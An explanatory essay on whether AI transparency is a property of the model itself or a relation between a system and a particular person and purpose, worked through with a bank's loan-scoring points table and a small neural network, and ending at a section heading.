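# What makes an AI system transparent: a model that is clear in itself, or users who understand it

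## The dispute and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is called transparent when people can see into it or understand it. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count that found transparency to be the most common principle in 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world. They also point out that the word is a metaphor, since people talk about knowing as if it were seeing. "Transparent" therefore sounds like praise and "black box" like criticism, even before anyone has settled who should be able to see what.

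People who call for transparent AI disagree about what makes a system transparent. Some want a model that is simple enough to understand in itself. Others care whether particular people, such as patients, actually understand it. Still others want the maker to publish how it built and tested the system. A system can easily meet one of these demands and fail the rest. For example, a company can publish two hundred pages about a system that nobody understands, and a bank can use a very simple model but keep it secret.

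### Models, parameters, training and test scores

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a score. The system's other parts include the screen people type into and the filters that block unwanted content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system containing several models.

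Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, contrasts older AI, in which programmers wrote the rules, with machine learning, in which people supply the data and the computer works out the rules. Because people wrote the older programs, another person could in principle read the code and follow it through to the output. If outsiders could not do so, it was probably because the owner did not want them to.

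A machine-learned model contains numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. Training sets these numbers. The computer runs the model on an example with a known answer, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and goes on to the next example. These examples make up the training data. To find out how well the trained model works, the developer runs it on examples not used in training and counts the correct answers, which gives a test score. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models.

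Most of today's well-known AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units, called neurons because they are loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. Developers choose the number of layers, the training procedure and the data, but not what the units end up responding to. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

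### A lender's model in two forms

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of 50,000 past loans, showing what the bank knew about each borrower and whether the borrower repaid. The developer trains a model on 40,000 of these records and holds back 10,000 for testing. If the model correctly predicts the outcome of 8,600 of the held-back loans, its test score is 86 per cent.

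From the same records the developer could produce two quite different models. One is a short points table, with points that a statistical procedure has fitted to the data and rounded to convenient numbers:

| What the loan officer enters | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the last two years | two or more: 0 | one: 15 | none: 30 |
| Share of income going to existing debts | over 40%: 0 | 20–40%: 15 | under 20%: 30 |
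| Years in current job | under 1: 0 | 1 to 4: 10 | 5 or more: 20 |
| Years with a bank account | under 2: 0 | 2 to 9: 10 | 10 or more: 20 |

The bank lends to anyone with 60 points or more. Take an applicant with one missed payment, 30 per cent of her income going to debts, three years in her job and eight years with an account. She gets 15, 15, 10 and 10 points for these, a total of 50, so the bank refuses her. Anybody who can add can check this and see that without the missed payment she would have scored 65 and got the loan.

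The other model is a neural network. It takes in forty facts about each applicant, including her postcode, and passes them through two layers of a hundred units each to a single output, the estimated chance that she will repay. It has 14,301 parameters, counting one extra adjustable number for each unit, and is tiny by the standards of the field. The bank owns the model file and can print it out.

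People usually call an AI model a black box partly because of its size, and for large models size alone is reason enough. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) accept that a model's published code and weights describe its behaviour completely, but they calculate that nobody could read and remember them in practice. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is extremely small by 2026 standards, takes up 56 billion bits even at a coarse 8 bits per parameter. Someone reading English day and night at an average pace takes in roughly 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about fourteen years. Remembering them would be impossible, since the record for reciting the digits of pi, 70,000 digits, amounts to at most 233,000 bits.

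The number of parameters is only part of what makes the lender's small network hard to understand. At one number a second, a person could read all 14,301 parameters in about four hours. With a calculator and a few weeks, the same person could work through the arithmetic for one applicant and arrive at, say, 0.41, but would still not know why the result was 0.41. One weight sets how strongly income feeds into unit 17, but unit 17 blends all forty facts in proportions set by training, and that blend need not match any concept a banker uses. Unlike the 15 in the points table, which stands for one missed payment, a number in the network has its effect only together with thousands of others.

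Some of what happens inside a neural network can be understood. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of these internal computations, found years ago that some individual neurons in language models kept track of quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But Barez and colleagues, who survey the field, still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

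Opacity, the lack of transparency, also depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes it to both systems and their users. A person may lack the training to follow a system that a specialist could follow, and even a specialist may face too many weights to work through. Secrecy is another cause. The bank understands its points table, but the table is opaque to an applicant who has never seen it.

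Banks also choose their models. The usual reason to prefer the network is that it may predict better, and Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) assume a trade-off between performance and transparency in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works on explaining AI. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that the gap in performance is often small, that whoever picks the algorithm controls how opaque the result will be, and that useful disclosures are often feasible even for models nobody can explain. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another but has interests of its own. If that argument is right, a bank's model is inscrutable partly because of the bank's own decision, and not only because of the mathematics.

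### The people around the model

Five parties come up repeatedly. The developer builds and trains the model, and may be the bank itself or an outside firm. The loan officer is the user, who types in the applicant's details and reads the result. The bank is the deployer, which puts the model to use and sets the cutoff at 60 points. The applicant is the affected person, who does not use the system. The auditor checks the system from outside. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which also uses a loan example, gives this job to regulators, who check compliance with data-privacy, anti-discrimination and fraud law.

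Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, describe much the same roles and add the earlier borrowers, whose records were used to train the model, perhaps without their knowledge. They also observe that the officer appears to make the decision but mostly doesn't. Senior staff have already set what happens at each score, and the officer passes on the outcome.

These people want different things from transparency. The developer wants to find faults and improve the model. The applicant wants to know what she could change to get a better score, or whether she has grounds to challenge the refusal. The bank may prefer that she not understand the model too well, because applicants who do could find ways to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. No definition of transparency will reconcile them, because they differ in their interests and not in how well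 they understand the term.

### "Understandable by itself"

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give the definition that frames the dispute. They call a model transparent "if by itself it is understandable". This seems to test the model alone, and of the two lending models, the points table appears to clearly pass and the network to clearly fail.

But "understandable" also involves a person. The same paper defines understandability as the characteristic of a model that makes a human understand how it works without any need to explain its internal structure. It calls understandability "a two-sided matter", which depends on the skills and aims of the audience as well as the clarity of the model, and it makes audience the cornerstone of explainable AI. Its definition of explainability begins with "Given a certain audience" and counts a model as explainable to the extent that it gives details or reasons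 that let those people follow how it works.

Logistic regression is a standard statistical formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The lender's points table works in a similar way. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that logistic regression clearly meets their criteria for a transparent model, but that non-experts may need charts or other added explanation to follow it, so it can "fall under both categories depending who is to interpret it".

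It is hard to hold both views. If transparency is a property of the model, the table is transparent even to an applicant who can't follow it, and the applicant just hasn't learned to read tables yet. If transparency depends on who is interpreting the model, "the table is transparent" is incomplete until we say to whom, like "the shelf is within reach". The definition could assume a standard reader who is comfortable with basic statistics, and a survey that has to sort hundreds of methods into two bins probably needs an assumption like that. But transparency would still depend on an audience that someone has chosen, and that audience may not include the applicant.

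The words "by itself" contain another ambiguity. They can mean that a person can understand the model by reading it, without added explanation, or that the system explains its own decisions. The bank could, for example, replace both models with a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, which reads the application and returns a decision with a paragraph of reasons. That system explains itself, in a sense, but its billions of parameters remain unreadable, so it is clear by itself only under the second meaning. The points table is clear by itself only under the first, because a person can read it but it offers no explanations.

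Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if it is clear without added explanation. They treat this as a passive characteristic and reserve "explainability" for the active one, where the model does something to clarify its workings. The two are easy to confuse now that many systems write out intermediate steps before they answer. Readers may find those steps clear, but that does not show that the steps match what the model computed.

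### Three accounts, and what each would give the applicant

Three accounts of transparency come out of all this.

*Transparency of the model* means that people can understand the model without added explanation. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished three levels at which this can apply: the whole model, its parts and its training procedure.

*Transparency to a person* means that a system is transparent only to someone who understands it well enough for some purpose. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who similarly defined opacity relative to a particular knower at a particular time.

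*Openness about the making*: transparency is publishing how a system was designed, trained, tested and governed.

Other writers divide the subject differently, and they sometimes use the same term for different things. Walmsley separates "functional" transparency, about a system's inner workings, from "outward" transparency, which includes why its developers built it and whether people know they are dealing with a machine. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines "institutional transparency" as public disclosure by organisations, and "algorithmic transparency" as how far the various people concerned can know the factors behind an output. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" much more narrowly, to mean an understanding of the training procedure.

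The choice between these accounts has practical consequences for the applicant with 50 points. If transparency is a property of the model, the bank achieves it by using the points table, even if it never shows her the table and sends her only a one-line refusal. If transparency is always to a person, the system isn't transparent to her until she understands enough for her own purpose, which probably means learning that one missed payment made the difference. If transparency is openness about how the system was made, the bank can publish the size of its training set and the 86 per cent test score. Journalists and rival lenders may find that useful, but she would learn only how the bank operates and nothing about her 50 points.

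If the bank uses the neural network instead of the points table, the model itself is opaque. The bank can still publish the same kinds of documents, but to make the refusal clear to the applicant, someone must be able to say accurately which facts about her lowered the score. Walmsley separates the question of why a system made one decision from the question of how it weighs its inputs in general. Anyone who knows how the points table weighs its inputs can work out from the applicant's details why she was refused. With a network, someone might be able to explain her refusal without being able to explain the model.

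The applicant may not need to understand the system at all. Walmsley argues that a person can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it, and suggests a right to contest decisions as a substitute where the inner workings are inaccessible. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) keeps the term "transparency" but defines it as meaningful when it connects to people's lives and lets them act. A bank would meet that standard by telling her to clear the missed payment from her record and apply again in two years, provided the advice is true, but not by sending her all 14,301 weights.

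## Transparency as a property of the model

If transparency is a property of the model, it does not depend on the applicant's needs. An inspector could tell whether the bank's model is transparent by studying the model alone, but it is hard to decide what the inspector should look for. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and separated three levels at which a model could be transparent.

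### Lipton's three levels

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output.

*Decomposability* is about the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.

*Algorithmic transparency* is about understanding how a model is trained. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, such as logistic regression, will arrive at a single solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training procedures worked well for reasons nobody fully understood.

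Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define the levels so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. As a model grows, it loses simulatability first and then decomposability. A small decision tree, a chart of questions ending in an answer, is simulatable. Once the tree is too big to take in as a whole, it is still decomposable but no longer simulatable. If it grows further and its inputs become complicated, only algorithmic transparency remains.

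They make the nesting work by changing what the last level means. They define algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to follow how the model gets from input to output, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) uses the term in much the same way. Lipton used it to mean transparency of the training procedure, and with that meaning the nesting fails, as a small example shows.

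### Two models worked by hand

Take a points table even shorter than the bank's:

| What the loan officer enters | Points |
|---|---|
| High income | +2 |
| Each missed payment | −3 |
| Over three years in the job | +1 |

The bank approves anyone with 1 point or more. An applicant has a high income (+2), one missed payment (−3) and five years in her job (+1). Her score is 0, so the bank refuses her. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 3 and got the loan.

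The table is simulatable, since the sum takes seconds. It is decomposable, because a missed payment lowers the score by 3 points whatever else is true of the applicant. Whether it is algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense depends on where the numbers came from, which the table doesn't show. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an algorithm that searches for the best whole-number points, and a collaborator who spent months adding, dropping and rounding items by hand. Both methods could produce the same table, but only the algorithm can come with a proof that no better table of that kind exists.

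A neural network with four hidden units between its inputs and its output can use the same three facts. It has 21 parameters: twelve weights leading into the hidden units, four leading out, and one constant added at each of the four hidden units and the output unit. Each hidden unit passes on its total, or zero if the total is negative. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Hidden unit | Weight on high income | Weight on missed payments | Weight on time in job | Constant | Total for this applicant | Weight at the output |
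|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5, so 0 | 1.1 |

With an output constant of −0.1, the result is 0.30 − 0.63 + 0.28 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.15. The bank lends only if the result is above zero, so it refuses her again. A person can do the whole calculation with a pencil in a few minutes.

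This network is simulatable, at least if simulating means working through the arithmetic, but it isn't decomposable. Unit 3 rises with income and missed payments and falls with time in the job, and bankers have no term for that combination. In a nested scheme, no model should pass the top level and fail the one below. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid the problem by denying all three levels to networks with several layers, whatever their size. They could also reply that simulating a model means thinking about it as a whole, and that working through the arithmetic doesn't count. That is a fair reading, and Lipton also speaks of contemplating the entire model at once. But an inspector would find it much harder to check whether someone has contemplated a model than to time a calculation.

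If the points table had 300 lines, each line would still be readable, but at ten seconds a line the officer would need fifty minutes per applicant and would make mistakes. Rudin raises this problem about COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 facts about each person, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. At the same rate, about 95 per cent of forms for the 300-line table would contain one, compared with 3 per cent for the three-line table.

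A model's transparency therefore depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because large ones could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The 21-parameter network is more transparent than the 300-line table if the test is how easily a person can work through the whole calculation, even though every line of the table makes sense and the network's hidden units don't.

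A decision tree can be far bigger than the part that any one decision uses. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions along every path can have 1,024 endings, but each applicant follows only one path. Rudin makes a similar point about a lender whose model is a long list of grounds for refusal. The list might contain hundreds of entries, all of which an auditor has to read, but the bank only has to show a refused applicant one that applies to her, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears.

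### Which models usually count

In practice, people classify models as transparent or opaque by type. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list six types as transparent: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule lists, nearest-neighbour models (which find the past cases most like the new one and predict the same outcome), generalised additive models (which draw a separate curve for each input and add up the values), and Bayesian models (which map how the probability of one thing depends on others). Their opaque types are large collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined, support vector machines (which separate cases with a mathematical boundary), and neural networks with more than one layer.

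Belle and Papantonis admit that this division is a convention. They note that a network with no hidden layer could count as simulatable, and that people call networks opaque partly because hardly anyone uses one that small. The convention still matters commercially. Lipton cites a technical report from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

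### The case for this account

The argument for placing transparency in the model can be set out as follows.

1. Anyone can check whether a model is transparent by inspecting it, without surveying users.
2. The result holds for every audience.
3. A transparent model needs no separate explanation, so a bad explanation cannot mislead anyone.
4. For many important decisions, a transparent model is as accurate as an opaque one.

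The first three are reasons to define transparency this way. With accuracy added, they become a reason to use such models.

Checking a model by inspection is convenient. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable models on 216 datasets. To compare the complexity of similar models, it counted non-zero weights in linear models and branching points and leaves in decision trees. A computer can do this counting overnight, while running 216 studies with human volunteers would have been impractical.

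The claim that transparency does not depend on the audience also has some merit. The applicant's score is 0 whether she, the loan officer or an auditor adds it up. If transparency depended on the reader, a bank could call its model transparent just by showing that its own analysts understand it.

Rudin's main argument is against using a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one, as many firms do. If the second model matched the first in every case, the firm could discard the first. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell which. When a bank uses a points table to refuse someone, the calculation is itself the explanation.

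Rudin adds that seeing how a model works helps people allow for what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but some may not know it is missing unless they can see the model. In the same way, a loan officer who knows that the missed payment was the bank's own error can see that it took exactly 3 points off the applicant's score, and add them back.

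Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation may use a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states that, under the strict rule, the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Proving this is far harder than trying a few models and giving up, and according to the paper, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

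### Testing the first three premises

Lipton's definition of simulatability relies on the phrase "reasonable time", and Lipton concedes that what counts as reasonable is subjective. The limits of the human mind narrow the range, but perhaps only to within several orders of magnitude, and three orders of magnitude separate one minute from two working days. What counts as reasonable also depends on the purpose. A few weeks of arithmetic is far too long for a loan officer with customers waiting, but might be acceptable to an auditor investigating why a bank collapsed.

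Preferences for smaller models also rest on facts and judgements about people. Rudin favours short models because people can hold only seven items in mind at once, give or take two. Billa and colleagues capped ordinary decision trees at six levels of questions because deeper trees would be hard to interpret.

I think a transparency standard can depend on its audience even if checking it takes no survey. Many standards work like this. A building code sets the height of a step to suit human legs, but the inspector needs only a tape measure. Similarly, anyone can check whether a model meets a limit of, say, ten lines, but someone had to choose ten with some reader and some task in mind.

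The same sum also doesn't mean the same thing to everyone. Suppose the bank replaces "high income" with "factor 7 above 0.31", a figure that a data company calculates from two hundred facts. The arithmetic is as easy as before, but the applicant can no longer tell why she got the 2 points. Lipton notes that decomposability rules out models with such engineered or anonymous inputs, and that linear models often need them to perform as well as neural networks, which can work on raw data. A defender of the account can consistently class the altered table as opaque, but the inspector then has to ask who understands factor 7, since the data company presumably does.

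Secrecy is a bigger problem for the view that transparency belongs to the model alone. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret, and she suspects that COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. On that view, COMPAS may well be transparent, even though no defendant can look inside it.

Readable weights can also mislead. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, whose weight in a model can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity. In an invented case, 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had the vaccine. Among the old, 20 per cent of the vaccinated and 30 per cent of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the rates are 2 and 4 per cent. The vaccine helps both groups, but a model that leaves out age compares all the vaccinated, of whom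 16.4 per cent catch flu, with all the unvaccinated, of whom 9.2 per cent do. It therefore gives vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk, and many people reading that weight would wrongly conclude that the vaccine makes flu more likely.

Rudin would answer that understanding how a model works is different from understanding how the world works. The weight accurately describes the model's calculation, and the mistake is to treat it as a fact about vaccines. This answer is good enough for the refused applicant, because she wants to know what the bank did with her missed payment. It is much less satisfactory for a doctor. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Using it to decide who needs urgent care would have been dangerous, even if its weights were easy to read. A readable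 weight at least gives the doctor something to object to. The premise about explanations therefore holds in a narrower form, since a transparent model prevents false accounts of its own calculation but does not prevent false conclusions about the world.

### Does a simple model cost accuracy?

Many people assume that more interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin reproduces a chart of this tradeoff from DARPA, the US military research agency, and points out that it isn't based on data and that its axes have no units.

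Rudin's best-known counterexample is a three-rule model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. This reflects badly on COMPAS but is weak evidence about modern machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition is a better test. The organisers asked for a black box plus an explanation, but interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports finding a short additive model in 3.15 seconds on a competition dataset for which the organisers had thought no accurate interpretable model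 existed.

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". Rudin argues that if this set of good models is large, it probably includes some simple ones, which would explain why simple models do so well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) turns this into a theorem under stated assumptions. The possible models can be pictured as points on a map, with similar models close together and the good ones filling a region. If every complicated model in the region has a simple one within a certain short distance, and four circles of that radius fit into the region without overlapping, then the region contains at least four good simple models, one in each circle.

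The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which will not hold everywhere. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, ties the argument to noisy problems, in which identical inputs can have different outcomes. In lending, for example, two borrowers with the same record may have different outcomes because one of them loses her job. No model can learn that from the record, so many models perform about equally well. Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate on language and on problems such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the same image always has the same correct label. Lipton worries that a general objection to black boxes would rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks.

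The theorem also doesn't find the simple model for anyone. The algorithm behind the three rules looks for the model with the smallest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy the designer will give up to be rid of one rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule gets in only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the training cases. Searching through all possible rule lists could take longer than the age of the universe, so the algorithm relies on theorems that exclude most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Shortcuts are riskier. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of a logistic regression, which is roughly how the bank made its four-line table, tends not to give accurate models.

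*TabArena* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets of the rows-and-columns kind that banks use. Neural networks performed best on average when the researchers combined several versions of each model. On small datasets the leader was TabPFNv2, a foundation model, which is a large network trained in advance for use on many different tables. The benchmark ranks models by Elo ratings, as in chess, and a model with a 400-point lead should win about 91 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. But Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so a model that is always slightly better gets the same rating as one that is always far ahead. The result of a comparison also depends on which simple models it includes. Rudin calls plain linear models too simple. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which an additive model can represent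 but a straight line cannot. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card as simple.

The opaque models may not stay entirely opaque, either. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found interpretable structure in the internal calculations of TabPFN models, but this does not make them simple enough for anyone to work through by hand.

In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, the choice of interpretable model mattered a great deal for predicting quantities but much less for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay. The best models for predicting quantities were explainable boosting machines, which add together many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom. Adding squared and combined inputs made them more accurate but multiplied their terms, so the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability,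 which Rudin calls a myth, reappeared among transparent models. On yes-or-no predictions, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and a simple probability model called naive Bayes did badly, but the results for the rest overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. Billa and colleagues also could not predict from a dataset's features which model would perform best.

An algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate tree took about a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary tree method. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate. The extra training time hardly matters for a bank that trains a model a few times a year.

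Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with one another, so their benchmark cannot show whether an opaque model would have done better. The bank would have to test this on its own loans. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with the simple model and moving to a complex one only if the gain in accuracy is statistically significant and large enough to matter, which the paper calls a judgement for the practitioner. If the network gets 8,700 of the 10,000 held-back loans right and the points table gets 8,600, the bank has to decide whether 100 more correct predictions justify using a model that its loan officers cannot read.

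## Transparency as a relation between a system and a person

A loan officer can use the bank's neural network every day without understanding how it produces its results. She knows what to type in and that a result above the cutoff means the applicant gets the loan, which may be all she needs for her job. So it makes sense to ask who is trying to understand the network, and for what purpose, before calling it opaque.

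### Humphreys's definition

Most philosophers who write about opacity start from a definition that was meant for computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was answering two critics who thought that simulations raised few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that a simulation runs through far more steps than any person or group could check, so people are no longer at the centre of the science they rely on. Slightly reworded, the definition is:

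A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if it has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t.

"Epistemic" means to do with knowledge. Humphreys doesn't say what makes an element relevant, but gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step that another finds trivial. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik counts an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the output or another element.

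Humphreys also defines a stronger kind of opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Zednik reads "impossible" as a practical matter of limited time, money and computing power, so better tools could make some of this knowledge possible.

Suppose the applicant has never seen the bank's points table. The table is opaque to her, but it becomes transparent once the bank sends her a copy and she adds up her 50 points, so it was never essentially opaque to her. The weights of a model that would take fourteen years to read are essentially opaque to every human being, at least if the weights are the relevant elements.

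### Adding the purpose

Which elements are relevant depends on what X is trying to do. "S is transparent" is therefore short for a longer claim:

S is transparent to person A for purpose P.

A time can be added where it matters. For the lender's two models, the answer changes with both A and P:

| Person A | Purpose P | Is the points table transparent? | Is the neural network transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
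| Loan officer | Enter an application and pass on the result | Yes | Yes |
| Loan officer | Tell the applicant what cost her the loan | Yes | No |
| Applicant with only a refusal letter | Find out what to change | No | No |
| Applicant with the model in front of her | Find out what to change | Yes | No |
| Auditor with the model and its list of inputs | Check whether postcode is an input | Yes | Yes |
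| Auditor with the model and its list of inputs | Find out how much postcode matters | Yes | Not by reading the weights |

The network passes twice and the points table fails once, although nobody has altered a number in either of them.

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) applies the same idea to hiring. For a recruiter, a candidate and an assessor, it identifies which questions each can get answered fully, which only partly, and which the structure of the system blocks. What each person can find out depends as much on how an employer deploys the tool as on the tool itself, so examining the tool alone is not enough to judge its transparency.

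### How a model works and what it represents

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif separates two questions that writers on opacity often treat as one. The first is whether opacity is a property of the system or a situation the observer is in. The second is whether opacity concerns how a model works or what the model represents in the world.

Greif's own view is that opacity is relative to people at two levels. Individuals differ in what they know and want to know, and humans in general can take in only certain kinds and amounts of information. A model can thus be opaque to one applicant because she never learned statistics, or to everyone because it is too large for any human to take in.

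Greif borrows two terms from the philosopher Florian Boge. A model is *h-opaque* if the observer cannot see how it operates, and *w-opaque* if she cannot see what it represents. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, define the terms a little differently in their report of Boge: h-opacity concerns how a network learns, and w-opacity concerns what it has learned. They also mention Kathleen Creel's division of transparency into knowledge of the algorithm, the code and the particular run. The difference between the two versions of h-opacity matters because someone could follow every calculation in a finished network without knowing how training produced the numbers in it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the training process may not know this, so more access would not help.

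A model can be clear in one of these ways and obscure in the other. Anybody can see how the points table adds 10 points for three years in a job, but it is less obvious whether those years reflect steadiness, age, or life in a town with one big employer. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that, and could not learn it from a printout of the weights.

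To explain the gap, Greif compares the computing elements of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing until they form words. In a painting, by contrast, a single brushstroke can stand for an object, and scientists who build a physical model likewise choose parts that resemble something. The same few computing operations can model almost anything, so nobody can tell from the operations alone what a model is about. Simplifying the model reduces its complexity but may not solve this problem. People also need something outside the model, such as knowledge of lending, to interpret its output.

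Humphreys later moved in this direction too. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys called the opacity of neural networks "representational", and in a paper with Alvarado asked whether some representations, which match no familiar concept, are permanently unknowable. Unit 17 in the lender's network, which blends forty facts, may be a small example of such a representation.

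### Who is in the dark

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) also treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and distinguishes types of opacity by who lacks the knowledge.

Opacity is *shallow* when the affected person doesn't know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out, as with the bank's secret points table. Müller considers this a matter of power, since the bank could give its reasons but chooses to say only that "the system has decided".

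*Standard* opacity extends to the analysts. The bank's own experts can print out the neural network and still not know why it refused someone.

*Deep* opacity is opacity that no analyst could ever remove. Müller's main example concerns data. Suppose the bank wants to publish its 50,000 loan records without names, and promises the borrowers that nobody will be able to identify them. Its analysts can test the records against every known method of identification, but not against methods that nobody has invented yet or other datasets that someone may release later. No analyst, however good, could therefore justify the promise.

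These distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. A court can end shallow opacity by ordering the bank to hand over the table, but an order won't help if the bank's analysts don't understand the model either. Deep opacity fits poorly with the other two because it concerns what people might one day do with the data, and choosing the simple points table over the network doesn't reduce it.

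Müller also gives a reason to care about transparency. When the bank refuses an applicant and she asks why, she wants the bank to justify the refusal as well as explain what caused it. Many of the purposes that could fill the P in the formula also involve seeking a justification.

### The argument step by step

The case for the relational account can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. To call a system opaque is to say that somebody lacks knowledge or understanding of it.
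2. People differ in what they know and understand, even when the system is the same.
3. What a person needs to know depends on what she wants to do.
4. If a system can be transparent to one person and opaque to another at the same moment, or transparent for one purpose and opaque for another, then transparency is not a property of the system alone.

The first three claims imply that transparency varies in this way. Together with the fourth, they imply that it is not a property of the system alone.

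The claims about people's knowledge and needs are hard to deny, but the opening premise is easier to reject, as Tomsett and colleagues in effect do. They use "transparency" for how much information a system provides about its workings and training data, and "interpretability" for how well a particular person can get and use that information. They accept that people differ, but treat the difference as a matter of interpretability. To that extent the dispute is about words, but the choice of word has consequences. A bank that posted all 14,301 weights online would score well on transparency in their sense, so a rule that demanded only "transparent" lending would do nothing for the applicant. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cannot reject the premise in this way, because they define a transparent model as an understandable one.

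Doboszewski and Elder distinguish "perspectival" opacity, which arises only for some users, from opacity due to sheer complexity, which affects all users equally. If a very large model is too complex for any human to follow, asking "transparent to whom?" seems to add little, but the user's purpose still matters. Writing about black hole imaging, they argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable by checking its results against independent methods, without examining its inner workings. An astronomer may therefore know enough to decide whether to believe an image without knowing enough to explain why the method produced it.

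The last premise is the weakest. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, yet solubility in water is still a property of salt. Transparency might be the same sort of property, and the compromise discussed below depends on this possibility.

### What each person has to understand

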